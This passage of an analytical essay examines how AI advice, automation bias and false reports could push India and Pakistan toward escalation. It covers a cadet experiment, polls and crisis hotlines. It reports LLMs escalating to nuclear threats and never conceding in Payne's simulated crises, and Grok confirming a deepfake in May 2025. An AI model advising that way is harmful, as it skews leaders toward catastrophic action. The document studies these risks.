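| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when its advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, but they were also much better at the task. The civilians' practice scores were barely better than chance, so they had little reason to prefer their own answers. The difference in how often they followed wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores, but they do not claim to have proved that military training caused it. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, but it made little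 difference to them whether the adviser was a person or an AI.

The last row of figures, in which people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice, probably exaggerates the difference. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to count rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

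Rejecting a machine's output can still have terrible results. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite mistake in 2003, when American Patriot air defence missile crews relied on faulty automated identification in two accidents that killed three people.

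The cadets were about 22 years old, were earning a little course credit and had seconds to look at a drawing. A general who has been awake for two nights may behave differently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises older research on aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people skip independent checks most often when they have too much else to attend to. It adds that language models' fluent explanations make their advice more believable.

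In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If chatbots' error rates keep falling from their 2025 levels, officers may catch a smaller share of the mistakes that remain.

Senior officers say they are cautious about AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports an October 2023 survey that asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges how far they would trust hypothetical AI systems in strategic decisions. A non-lethal purpose, precision, some human control and international oversight each increased their trust. But the survey measured attitudes, and an officer who sincerely favours human control can still approve an AI-written summary in the middle of the night without reading its sources.

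### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

An officer might also ask a language model what to do next. In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play national leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns.

The two states in the game were fictional and loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both chose at the same moment from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident. The opponent saw the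 action but could not tell that it was accidental.

In 95 per cent of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, and 76 per cent reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting line, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of actions. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times, twice because the accident rule escalated GPT-5.2's choice and once because Gemini chose it.

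GPT-5.2 lost every game that had no deadline, because it held back while its opponents advanced, but won 75 per cent of the games that had one by escalating sharply as time ran out. A military that tested a model in an exercise without time pressure could conclude that it gave restrained advice, then get very different advice in the last hour of an ultimatum.

The scoring system explains some of the aggression. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a side with enough territory won the game. The players did not have to govern destroyed cities afterwards. Payne acknowledges other limits, including the small number of games and scenarios and the likelihood that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested, which has since happened. He also says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

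Earlier tests with other rules gave similar results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which five models played wargames and all were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation. The worst was the only one not trained on human feedback. This fits Payne's suggestion that such training had made GPT-5.2 more restrained, though one model is weak evidence. Payne also cites a 2024 comparison in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

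No humans played Payne's game, so its results are not evidence of how people behave under nuclear threat. Leaders in South Asia have repeatedly made concessions, which the models never did, as when Imran Khan released the captured pilot in 2019. The simulations are more useful as a warning about AI advice. If a staff officer asks a model for options, it may omit the kind of small concession that ended an earlier crisis. Chernavskikh and Palayer warn that opaque recommendations from such systems can bias a leader towards acting.

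### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented figures to show how much an AI checker's answer should change someone's belief in a report. Someone posts anonymously that the enemy has moved missiles to the border. Before anyone checks it, the report has a 5 per cent chance of being true. The AI checker confirms 80 per cent of true reports and wrongly confirms 15 per cent of false ones.

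Out of 10,000 such reports, 500 are true and 9,500 are false. The checker confirms 400 of the true ones and 1,425 of the false ones, so only about 22 per cent of the 1,825 confirmed reports are true. Although the checker judges most reports correctly, most of those it confirms are false because false reports are so much more common.

Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a report is true after a checker confirms it as *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*), where *p* is the chance before the check, *a* is the share of true reports the checker confirms and *b* is the share of false reports it confirms. Here each independent confirmation multiplies the odds that the report is true by *a*/*b* = 0.80/0.15, or about 5.3.

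| What the leader hears | Chance that the report is true |
|---|---|
| The report alone | 5% |
| One confirmation | 22% |
| Two independent confirmations | 60% |
| Three independent confirmations | 89% |
| Three confirmations from tools repeating the same source | 22% |
| Three confirmations, with an even chance that the tools shared a source | 31% |
| One rejection | 1% |

If three AI tools independently confirm a report, it is very likely to be true. But if all three repeated the same television story, the second and third answers add nothing. Not knowing whether they did weakens the evidence almost as much. When there is an even chance that all three relied on one source, their agreement raises the probability that the report is true only to 31 per cent, because a shared source is by far the most likely reason for three tools to confirm a false report at once.

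Automation bias affects the calculation through *b*. Suppose the leader believes that the checker wrongly confirms only 1 per cent of false reports, when it confirms 15 per cent. The same single confirmation then makes the report seem 81 per cent likely to be true, even if the leader makes no other mistake.

### When a doubtful report is worth acting on

A leader may have reason to act on a report that is probably false if ignoring a true report would do more harm than acting on a false one. Let *C* be the harm from acting on a false report and *L* the harm from ignoring a true one. If the report has probability *p* of being true, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*C* from acting and *pL* from ignoring it. Acting is therefore better when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

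If ignoring a true report would be ten times as bad as acting on a false one, a leader should act when the probability that the report is true exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The unchecked report has a 5 per cent chance of being true, so the leader should not act on it. One confirmation raises that chance to 22 per cent, and the leader should then act, even though 78 per cent of confirmed reports in this example are false. A single mistaken confirmation can therefore lead a leader who weighs everything correctly to act on a false report.

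With these figures, one confirmation changes the decision only if *L* is between about 3.6 and 19 times *C*. Below that range even a confirmed report is too doubtful to act on, and above it the leader should act on the rumour without confirmation.

A wrong rejection can do similar damage. Suppose intelligence officers already suspect an attack, so a genuine warning is initially judged 25 per cent likely to be true. If the checker dismisses it, that estimate falls to about 7 per cent and the leader stands down.

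The threshold depends on what "acting" means. If the choice is whether to launch nuclear weapons, *C* is a nuclear war that nobody else was starting, and *L* can hardly be ten times worse. The threshold would then be far higher than 9 per cent, and an adviser who used that figure would be making a catastrophic mistake. If the choice is whether to move missiles out of their garrison, *C* includes the enemy's reaction. The trucks can drive back the next day, but an enemy satellite may photograph them first, and American analysts may have misread just such a movement in 1999. A leader who leaves out the enemy's reaction will make *C* too small and set the threshold too low.

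The rule also assumes that the leader must choose now. Pakistan's leaders took a third option after the Balakot raid and waited for daylight. Waiting is often the best choice if a few hours will bring good evidence, and it has few drawbacks if the damage has already happened.

### What radar, satellites and human sources add

One largely correct objection to the example is that no prime minister relies on a chatbot. Leaders have radar, satellites, intercepted calls and spies, and these should carry far more weight than an AI's opinion of a video. Suppose the leader in the example also has a sensor that detects 95 per cent of real missile movements and gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time. If the sensor detects no movement, the chance that the confirmed report is true falls from 22 per cent to 1.4 per cent, well under the threshold.

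Sensors help least when there is no time to consult them properly, as at Nur Khan. Chernavskikh and Palayer note that because India and Pakistan are neighbours, each has reason to fear the fallout from its own nuclear weapons, but short flight times also press a leader to decide quickly. AI might ease this pressure a little. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, accept that software could spot an attack sooner in large amounts of data and so give leaders more time.

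An AI warning system could raise false alarms, and people may fear that it will miss a real attack. There have been few nuclear crises, so engineers have little real data to train such software on. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the alarm to be false.

Distance and secrecy also limit sensors. To learn what has happened at a site inside the other country, leaders depend on satellites and informants. A satellite has to be overhead, and clouds block ordinary cameras. Even a clear picture can mislead, since a hole in a roof may be too small to see. Informants near the site may repeat what they saw on television.

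Combining all this information by machine may also hide conflicts between sources. A commander who looks separately at a radar plot, a satellite photograph and an intercepted message can notice when one of them disagrees with the others. If software merges them into one picture and marks a field as a missile site, he sees only one judgement, even though it draws on several sensors.

Finally, no sensor measures intentions. The radar track of the stray missile in 2022 would have looked the same whether or not anyone had meant to fire it. Such a track doesn't change the odds that a launch was deliberate, so the leader relies on what he already believed about the other side. False reports in the preceding days can change those beliefs. If a week of rumours had raised the starting chance in the example from 5 per cent to 20 per cent, the same confirmation would have taken it to 57 per cent.

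## Public pressure on leaders during a crisis

False reports can also lead the public to put pressure on leaders. South Asian Voices, an online magazine of the Stimson Center, recounts that on 7 May 2025 a student in New Delhi panicked when television channels falsely reported that Pakistan had struck her home town, Sopore, in Indian-held Kashmir. India's leaders could have checked the report with the army, but viewers could not, and many analysts fear that frightened or triumphant viewers could push a government into a wider war. Others think that false beliefs have helped India and Pakistan stop fighting, because each public thought its own side had won.

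### From a rumour to a decision

The case for danger runs as follows.

1. A false report spreads, either of an enemy atrocity or of a victory over the enemy.
2. People expect more from their own government. After an atrocity they want revenge, and after a victory they want the army to finish the job.
3. Restraint looks like weakness, because people judge it against events that never happened.
4. The leader, fearing the political price, orders a larger attack or refuses to stop.

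Researchers have documented in detail how false reports spread in May 2025. They have much less evidence that the reports raised public expectations, and very little that those expectations changed a leader's decision.

The argument is plausible in South Asia partly because each public already thinks badly of the other country. Pew Research Center's *India and Pakistan* (2026) describes surveys of 3,566 Indians and 1,039 Pakistanis between February and May 2026. Some 65 per cent of Indians had a very unfavourable view of Pakistan, and 73 per cent of Pakistanis had the same view of India. In each country, most people thought their own side was committed to good relations and the other was not. Someone who holds that view has little reason to doubt a report of an enemy atrocity.

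### Audience costs

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) presents a theory of why leaders find it hard to back down. It models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. In the model, a leader who backs down after a public threat or commitment suffers political damage at home, known as audience costs, and this damage grows the longer the public confrontation lasts.

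Suppose a leader thinks he would lose 10 points by going to war, and 2 points for each day of public confrontation if he backs down. On the third day he would rather back down, for a loss of 6 points, but after the fifth day he would rather fight. An opponent who knows this and does not want war should give way early, which is why Fearon thought democracies could make more credible threats. But if both leaders pass that point before either learns how determined the other is, they go to war over something neither thought worth a war at the start.

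There is little evidence from real crises that the public punishes leaders for backing down from threats. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any cases. Leaders usually keep their threats vague so that nobody can show they broke their word. Voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches an earlier speech, and they care about national honour whether or not anyone has made a threat.

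After Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, President Jimmy Carter's approval rating rose from 32 to 61 per cent, and most Americans opposed a rescue attempt. By March 1980, 60 per cent thought he should have taken stronger action. Carter threatened force only in April, after public opinion had shifted, and the rescue mission he launched a week later failed. Many Americans thought him weak and incompetent, but Snyder and Borghard found no one who complained directly that his actions had not matched his threats.

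Snyder and Borghard also examined India's 1962 war with China. In September 1959 Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru published diplomatic letters about the disputed border, and Indians learned of the quarrel for the first time. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argued that Nehru was then trapped by the public anger he had stirred up. Snyder and Borghard think the case is less simple, because Nehru left himself some room to bargain over the boundary and each government believed it would win a fight. That kind of misperception can lead to war even without pressure from voters.

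A rough formula for the political penalty for stopping combines the two views: *P* = *A* + *H* − *V*. *A* is the audience cost of dropping a public threat, *H* is the penalty for a policy that a hawkish public finds too soft, and *V* is the credit for any victory the leader can claim. A leader will stop when *P* is smaller than the harm he expects from fighting on. Snyder and Borghard's evidence suggests that *A* is usually small. But a false atrocity report raises *H*, so it could put pressure on a leader who has made no threats. A false report of victory raises *V*, which makes stopping easier, but it may also raise *H* if people ask why the army should stop while it is winning.

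*A* may matter more in the next crisis than in past ones. Pervaiz (2026), in South Asian Voices, compares Indian and Pakistani accounts of May 2025 and notes India's declaration that it will treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war. The declaration leaves the time and method of response open, the kind of loophole Snyder and Borghard describe. India took 12 days to respond in 2019 and 15 in 2025. But a future prime minister who did not respond at all would clearly break the promise.

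### Surveys before the 2025 crisis

Most research on audience costs concerns leaders who start a confrontation. *Public Opinion and Crisis Behavior in a Nuclearized South Asia*, by Clary, Lalwani and Siddiqui (2021), concerns leaders who must decide how to answer a provocation. They ran a survey experiment with 1,823 people in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province, and found more support for escalating than for de-escalating, even when the leader had made no earlier threat. In the formula's terms, *H* was large although *A* was zero.

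People also supported escalation more when a military leader ordered it than when a civilian did, but military leaders got no more support than civilians for de-escalating. Leaders could lose less support for holding back by explaining how dangerous a conflict would be, but they would still have won more support by escalating.

These incentives alone would make Pakistan's army chiefs slow to stop a fight, but Yusuf and Zeb credit General Bajwa with proposing the captured pilot's release in 2019, and General Munir agreed to seek a ceasefire in 2025. The experiment measured what people in one province would reward in an imagined crisis, and Indian voters may respond differently. Leaders also weigh the enemy's next move, foreign pressure and the state of their own forces.

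Stimson Center's *Confidence and Nationalism in Modi's India* reports a 2022 survey of 7,000 Indian adults by the same three researchers and Neelanjan Sircar. Respondents had strong confidence in the government's ability to defend the country, and a majority expected American military support in a war with China or Pakistan. In the May 2025 crisis, the United States made diplomatic phone calls rather than giving military support. The Morning Context's *Majoritarian nationalism is complicating India's China challenge*, which discusses the same survey, warned that an inflated view of Indian military power would make it hard for leaders to step back. That inference is reasonable, but confidence in the army could also help a leader who wants to stop, since confident voters may not see a ceasefire as a defeat.

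### Reactions to the ceasefire of May 2025

The polling firm CVoter questioned Indian adults from 10 to 12 May 2025, starting on the day of the ceasefire, and The Quint published the results in *Majority Satisfied With India's Response to Pak; Divided on Ceasefire*. Gallup Pakistan interviewed just over 750 people a few days later, according to The Standard's *Majority of Pakistanis Believe Ceasefire Was Good Decision*.

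| | India (CVoter) | Pakistan (Gallup Pakistan) |
|---|---|---|
| The ceasefire | 42.6% fully support it, 29.3% do not support it at all | 91% call it a good decision, 6% a bad one |
| The outcome | 44.9% say India was completely successful, 36.5% partly, 13.2% not at all | 96% say Pakistan won |
| How long the other side will comply | 25.6% say some hours, 35.3% some days, 3.7% forever | 52% expect India to comply fully or somewhat, 34% not at all |
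| The armed forces | 92.3% have a lot of trust in them | 97% rate their performance good or very good |

Most people in both countries thought their own side had done well, but Pakistanis welcomed the ceasefire almost unanimously while Indians were divided. Pakistanis may have seen holding off a stronger neighbour as a victory, while Indians who had heard television falsely report the fall of Islamabad may have found a ceasefire disappointing. The polls don't show whether this explanation is right, because neither pollster is reported to have asked which false stories people believed. Some Pakistanis may also have hesitated to criticise the army to an interviewer.

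Support for ending the war did not depend only on goodwill. In the Gallup poll, 87 per cent of Pakistanis blamed India for starting the war, yet 49 per cent wanted normal trade with it.

The share of Indians completely satisfied with the Modi government's response fell from 68.1 per cent before the ceasefire announcement to 63.3 per cent after it, and the share completely dissatisfied rose from 5.3 to 10.2 per cent. The Quint gives no sample size, and the announcement came on the afternoon of the survey's first day, so the "before" figures may rest on only a few hours of interviews. Even if the drop was real, nearly two-thirds of Indians remained completely satisfied.

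A second Indian poll was more favourable but less reliable. Lokmat Times reported that 66 per cent of 7,463 respondents thought the operation had completely succeeded in "teaching Pakistan a lesson". Some 72 per cent called crossing into a nuclear-armed country's territory a "major success of the century", a phrase that probably came from the pollster.

In Pakistan, voters rewarded the ruling party for a perceived victory. The Diplomat's *Military's Popularity Surge Reshapes Pakistan's Political Landscape After India Clashes* (2025) points to a by-election in Sialkot, in Punjab, where the party's vote share rose from 41 per cent in 2024 to 59 per cent in May 2025. One by-election is weak evidence, but other politicians will have noticed the result.

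All these figures measure public opinion after the decision to stop fighting. Leaders act on what they expect the public to do, but no poll recorded what Modi or Munir expected on the morning of 10 May.

#### The abuse of Vikram Misri

After India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announced the ceasefire, he and his daughter received online abuse, and he locked his X account. Nabiya Khan (2025), in *The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink*, connects the abuse to the false reports of the preceding days. People who had read that India was crushing Pakistan had to make sense of a ceasefire, and some of them blamed Misri for it.

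The explanation is convincing for at least some abusers, since they had little else to be angry about if India was winning. But Misri is a career civil servant who was passing on a decision, and voters could not remove him. The abuse came too late to affect that decision, but it may make officials more reluctant to announce the next ceasefire.

Social media was a poor guide to public opinion. Only about one in ten Indians was completely dissatisfied with the government after the ceasefire, so a minister who relied on social media that evening would have overestimated the political risk of stopping. Khan argues that false narratives, once they harden, "close off diplomatic exits", but in this case both governments agreed to a ceasefire after three days of intense misinformation.

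### Officials who said the public moved them

Joyojeet Pal, who studies social media and politics at the University of Michigan, told The Washington Post that if online discourse gets out of control, a government may have to do things it would otherwise avoid "because now blood has to be spilled" (quoted in Hindi, 2025, *Pal: The role of misinformation in the India-Pakistan conflict*). He told The Guardian that misinformation in May 2025 "had the power" to push the two countries closer to war. The headline of Hindi's second article on his views makes the stronger claim that it did. Pal described how online anger could put pressure on a government but did not name a decision that this pressure explains.

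Manohar Parrikar, India's defence minister from 2014 to 2017, came closest to confirming that public pressure influences leaders. After Indian soldiers attacked militants along the border with Myanmar in June 2015, a journalist asked a junior minister, Rajyavardhan Singh Rathore, whether India would do the same on its western border. Two years later Parrikar said that the question had pained him, and that the next day he told the army to prepare, according to Business Standard's *Media query prepared Army for surgical strike across LoC* (2017). India raided militant sites across the Line of Control in September 2016.

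Press Trust of India, a news agency, ran a similar story about a later speech and then corrected it. According to the correction, in Firstpost's *Manohar Parrikar says surgical strikes were planned after ambush on army convoy* (2017), Parrikar had been insulted by an ambush that killed 18 soldiers in Manipur, not by the journalist's question. But the corrected story still quotes him as saying that "one question" had hurt him and that preparations began on 9 June 2015.

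Parrikar was telling friendly audiences a success story and may have embellished it. The journalist's question did not involve a false report, and it led only to preparations. The raids came 15 months later, after the attack on Indian soldiers at Uri. Still, a former minister has said that a taunt on television influenced military planning, which makes it harder to dismiss public pressure entirely.

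Harold Saunders, who handled the Middle East at the State Department, gave similar testimony about the Iran hostage crisis. He recalled a feeling in the Carter administration that "the patience of the American people was running out". That pressure also came from a real event.

No Indian or Pakistani official appears to have said publicly that a false report forced a decision, and officials would be reluctant to admit it. They also have a motive to exaggerate public anger during a crisis, because a minister can seek better terms by telling Washington that his voters will not let him back down.

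### How false beliefs can calm a crisis

Defense One's *India's and Pakistan's Lies Thwarted a War* (2019) argues that falsehoods gave both governments a way out of two crises. In 1999 India kept describing the intruders at Kargil as militants after it knew that many were Pakistani soldiers. This provoked less anger in India than the truth would have, and it protected Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, who had begun a peace process with Pakistan and faced an election. Later the United States let Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, keep up the same story so he could withdraw without publicly humiliating his army. The deception was limited, since by June India was showing other governments transcripts of Pakistani generals' calls.

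Denial can work the same way. *Narrating Victory, Enabling Exit* (2026), in South Asian Voices, notes that when India announced its September 2016 raids, Pakistan denied they had happened. Pakistan therefore had no acknowledged attack to avenge, and Indians could celebrate.

In 2019 Indians could celebrate the claims about the Balakot airstrike and the downing of a Pakistani F-16, while Pakistanis could celebrate the capture of an Indian pilot and their prime minister's gesture in returning him. But people on both sides held comforting beliefs well before the fighting stopped. Pakistan said the Indian bombs had killed nobody, yet it retaliated the next day. Most Indians already considered Balakot a triumph on the night of 27 February, when India was reportedly preparing to fire missiles.

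A columnist in ThePrint wrote during the crisis that the pilot's capture had spoiled the government's story and left India without a clear way to de-escalate and still declare victory. The pilot's return gave India that option again. It did more to end the crisis than any of the false claims, although the F-16 story probably helped the government present the outcome as a win.

The fullest version of the calming argument concerns the 2025 crisis. According to *Narrating Victory, Enabling Exit*, both governments could claim victory because Pakistan's main success came on the first night and India's on the last, so each could point to its own success and pass over the other's. Indian television channels ran the headline "Pakistan Surrenders" within minutes of the ceasefire taking effect, according to Chance in *India and Pakistan both claim victory*.

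The order of events mattered, and the article warns that future conflicts may not repeat it. If India had lost its aircraft on the last night, its government would have found a ceasefire much harder to explain. Pakistan could claim victory from the morning of 7 May but fought on for three more days. In both crises, claiming victory seems to have made it easier to stop for leaders who already wanted to for other reasons, such as American pressure and fear of what would come next.

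The governments also influenced what their publics believed. India blocked thousands of X accounts and temporarily blocked the news site The Wire after it published a Pakistani claim about a downed Indian jet. Pakistan banned YouTube channels run from India. A leader who can suppress doubts about a victory has less to fear from public opinion than the escalation argument assumes, at least until a loss becomes too visible to hide.

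### Inflated beliefs and the next crisis

Claims of military success that make it easier to stop fighting may make the next crisis worse. Defense One argued in 2019 that if India's account was inflated, Indians would come to expect too much from military force, and future governments might feel compelled to meet those expectations. Daniel Markey, an American specialist on South Asia, argued in a paper reported by Dawn that India's mischaracterisation of the Balakot raid raised questions about its ability to handle later crises.

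Pervaiz calls competing victory claims a "double-edged sword". They give both sides room to back down, but they also make the first use of force seem justified and can complicate the next crisis. Defense One goes further than Pervaiz and predicts that the public will demand more force.

India's conduct since then fits the prediction. It raided sites close to the Line of Control in 2016, bombed Balakot in 2019 and struck deep in Pakistani Punjab in 2025, and it claimed success each time. But other things besides public expectations had changed by 2025. The gunmen at Pahalgam killed tourists, and India had better drones and missiles. These changes might have led to the larger operation even if every Indian had known that the bombs at Balakot missed.

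Inflated claims could also mislead the people who plan the next war. In a 2026 volume, the retired Pakistani general Khalid Kidwai wrote that Pakistan had destroyed eight Indian aircraft, including a drone, and hit 26 military sites, and that India needed a "rescue ceasefire". On the Indian side, 78 per cent of respondents in the poll reported by Lokmat Times agreed that India had pierced Pakistan's nuclear deterrence shield. Kidwai argues instead that India's initial decision to spare military targets proved that deterrence had held.

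If Indian leaders expect Pakistan to give way under heavier strikes, and Pakistani generals expect India to seek rescue after a few losses, each side will wait for the other to stop. Pervaiz cites the Pakistani analyst Naeem Salik, who compares the 2025 crisis to an elevator that skipped the lower floors. When a crisis starts at a higher level of escalation, there is less time for anyone to discover that claims of victory in the last one were exaggerated.

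### Where a chatbot's verdict could matter

Nobody has traced a leader's decision to a chatbot's answer, so any account of how chatbots might add to public pressure is inference. The clearest risk is that a chatbot falsely confirms an atrocity. If a frightened viewer had asked Grok about the supposed strike on Sopore and Grok had confirmed it, the viewer would have had what looked like independent proof, and more reason to want revenge.

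When a chatbot confirms a false report of victory, the effect on public pressure is harder to judge. In May 2025 Grok told users that the deepfake of Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets was real. An Indian who believed it might have decided that India had made its point and could stop, or that Pakistan was collapsing and India should press on. A chatbot could also increase public demand for force if it dismissed genuine photographs of a crashed Indian Rafale as fake, because Indians who trusted it would underestimate the likely losses in another round of fighting.

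Accurate chatbot answers could cause trouble too. Suppose that on 1 March 2019, as the captured pilot came home, millions of Indians had asked a reliable chatbot whether the raid had killed 300 militants and whether he had shot down an F-16. It would have told them there was no good evidence for either. Modi's government, weeks from an election, would have lost much of the apparent victory that made it easy to stop escalating. The same answers a year later would have carried less risk and might have lowered public expectations before the next attack.

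Any of these effects would probably be small at present, because few people see a typical Grok reply, while television channels reach millions. Researchers have not tested how far Indians and Pakistanis would accept a chatbot's answer that went against their own country. Such an answer would matter more if a news anchor or a minister read it out as proof.

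## Safeguards against acting on false information

India and Pakistan were making agreements to avoid misreading each other before either had openly tested a nuclear weapon. Such agreements, known as confidence-building measures, include hotlines and advance notice of missile tests. Most of the two countries' measures survived the fighting of May 2025, but they cover missiles, aircraft and nuclear sites, not fake videos or chatbots. Protection against those would have to come mainly from rules inside governments, on platforms and in newsrooms.

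| Measure | What it provides | May 2025 | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military hotline | A telephone line between the armies' operations chiefs | Officers used it on 7 and 10 May | In use after the ceasefire |
| 1988 agreement on nuclear sites | No attacks on them, and a yearly exchange of lists | No evidence that either side broke it | Lists exchanged on 1 January 2026 |
| 1991 agreements on exercises and airspace | Notice of large exercises; combat aircraft keep 10 km from the other's airspace | Drones and missiles crossed the border | The airspace text sets no end date |
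| 2005 agreement on missile tests | Three days' notice of ballistic missile tests | Did not cover missiles fired in combat | Notices continued in 2026 |
| 2007 agreement on nuclear accidents | Immediate notice of a dangerous accident | No known accident | Last announced extension ran to 2022 |

### The hotline between the armies

The hotline connects the Indian and Pakistani directors general of military operations, who oversee their armies' day-to-day activity. It can clear up a false report only if one of them calls and the other believes him. McClafferty notes that the hotline went unused in some earlier crises because each side feared that the other would use it to deceive. India also did not use it after the stray missile of 2022.

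Interviewees told McClafferty that officers on both sides kept using the line throughout the May 2025 crisis, which she takes as a sign that it retained some credibility. However, the calls with known times were on 7 and 10 May, before and after the two nights when Pakistan was denying its drone attacks. Sood, writing about the rivalry as a whole, sees a "crisis management deficit" in the failure to use established channels. Both judgements fit the evidence if the officers had a line they were willing to use and the politicians did not.

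The hotline can easily fail for a few hours, as it did on the last morning of the fighting. Pakistan's director called at 9.15 Indian time on 10 May, but his Indian counterpart, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, was reportedly in a meeting. Later that morning Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, spoke to India's foreign minister. According to an Indian newspaper report that McClafferty cites, Rubio said Pakistan was willing to stop fighting, and the minister replied that the offer had to come through the hotline. Around noon Pakistan's foreign minister repeated the request through his country's mission in New Delhi. The two directors spoke at 1.15 pm, four hours after the first attempt.

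If a false report of a new attack had reached either army during those hours, the two officers best placed to correct it would not have been in contact. India may have preferred to keep Pakistan waiting. But if the meeting was the real reason for the delay, a deputy with authority to take the call would have prevented it.

The directors also cannot decide to stop a war. They work out the terms after political leaders have agreed to stop, so the hotline is of little use while a prime minister still wants to fight. The hotline was more useful after the ceasefire. Dawn reported that the directors' first talks implied some troops would return to their peacetime positions. Three days later their offices agreed to continue the military measures for reducing border tensions, according to ThePrint's *India, Pakistan DGMOs agree to extend measures aimed at reducing border tensions* (2025). Pakistan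 described this as an extension of the ceasefire until 18 May.

A separate hotline, dating from 2004, links the two foreign secretaries, the top civil servants in their foreign ministries. After the hoax call of 2008, Pakistan's foreign secretary could have used it to ask his Indian counterpart whether the minister had telephoned. But the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) found no record of anyone using it in a crisis.

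The International Crisis Group (2025), which studies how to prevent wars, wants both governments to open back channels and keep them active outside crises. This is sound advice because an officer is more likely to believe a denial from someone whose earlier denials he has been able to check. The group also hopes such talks will lead Pakistan to take verifiable steps against anti-India militants and India to drop its new policy on reprisals. Neither government has much reason to make these concessions just to improve its telephone contacts.

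### The promise not to attack nuclear sites

A series of alarms led to the 1988 agreement. In 1981 Israeli jets bombed Osirak, an unfinished reactor in Iraq, and Pakistan began to worry about its own plants. According to *Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024), Pakistan reportedly received intelligence in 1984 of an Indian and Israeli plan to attack Kahuta, its uranium enrichment site. It responded by displaying its new air power, which American satellites could see. India feared that Pakistan would use its new American F-16s against Indian reactors. Brasstacks, a huge Indian military exercise in 1986–87, revived Pakistani fears of an attack.

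India and Pakistan each promised not to take, encourage or join in any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. The ban covers reactors, fuel plants, enrichment sites and any place that stores significant quantities of radioactive material. It has no exceptions, whereas the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions protect only nuclear power stations and lift the protection in some circumstances. Every 1 January the two governments exchange lists of their sites' latitudes and longitudes.

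India and Pakistan have never missed a yearly exchange of lists of their nuclear installations. In April 2025 Pakistan claimed the right to suspend all its agreements with India, according to ThePrint's *What's the India-Pakistan civil nuclear facilities 'non-attack' pact*, but diplomats in Islamabad and New Delhi still handed over the lists on 1 January 2026. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026) and *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026), from India's state broadcaster News On AIR, give matching accounts of the exchange. The Indian report describes it as the 35th in a row.

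The agreement could help against a rumour like the Kirana Hills story of May 2025. A Pakistani official who knew that India had kept its promise for over three decades would have had a reason to doubt the story. But the agreement has no procedure for asking about a suspected breach. Its lists also omit newly built facilities, according to the Stimson Center, and NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* notes that each side has questioned whether the other's list is complete. Analysts assume that the lists omit places connected with nuclear weapons as well. The agreement's definition of a nuclear facility could be read to include a warhead store, which holds radioactive material, but Indian planners could not deliberately avoid a store if they did not know where it was.

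The promise also does not cover an air base near a nuclear headquarters, so India could strike Nur Khan without breaking it.

India has repeatedly proposed adding civilian and economic targets to the agreement, and Pakistan has refused. Others want to add large dams or an exchange of information on terrorist threats. Akhtar and Neog, a Pakistani and an Indian scholar, are wary of these ideas because they think the agreement has lasted by being narrow and simple. Requiring each country to answer questions about a rumoured strike would be a smaller change and would leave the original promise intact.

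*Military Confidence Building Measures between India and Pakistan* (2025), from the Indian land warfare think tank CLAWS, calls the nuclear measures the most successful. They have the best record of compliance, but exchanging a list once a year is easy. The hotline has a patchier record but did more to end the fighting in 2025.

### Exercises, flights and missile tests

In April 1991 India and Pakistan signed agreements on military exercises and on airspace. The first requires advance notice of large exercises and troop movements, so that neither army mistakes training for an invasion. If it had existed a year earlier, the two countries would have had a better way to judge each other's movements than American attachés' observations near the border. But an army preparing a real attack can announce its movements as an exercise.

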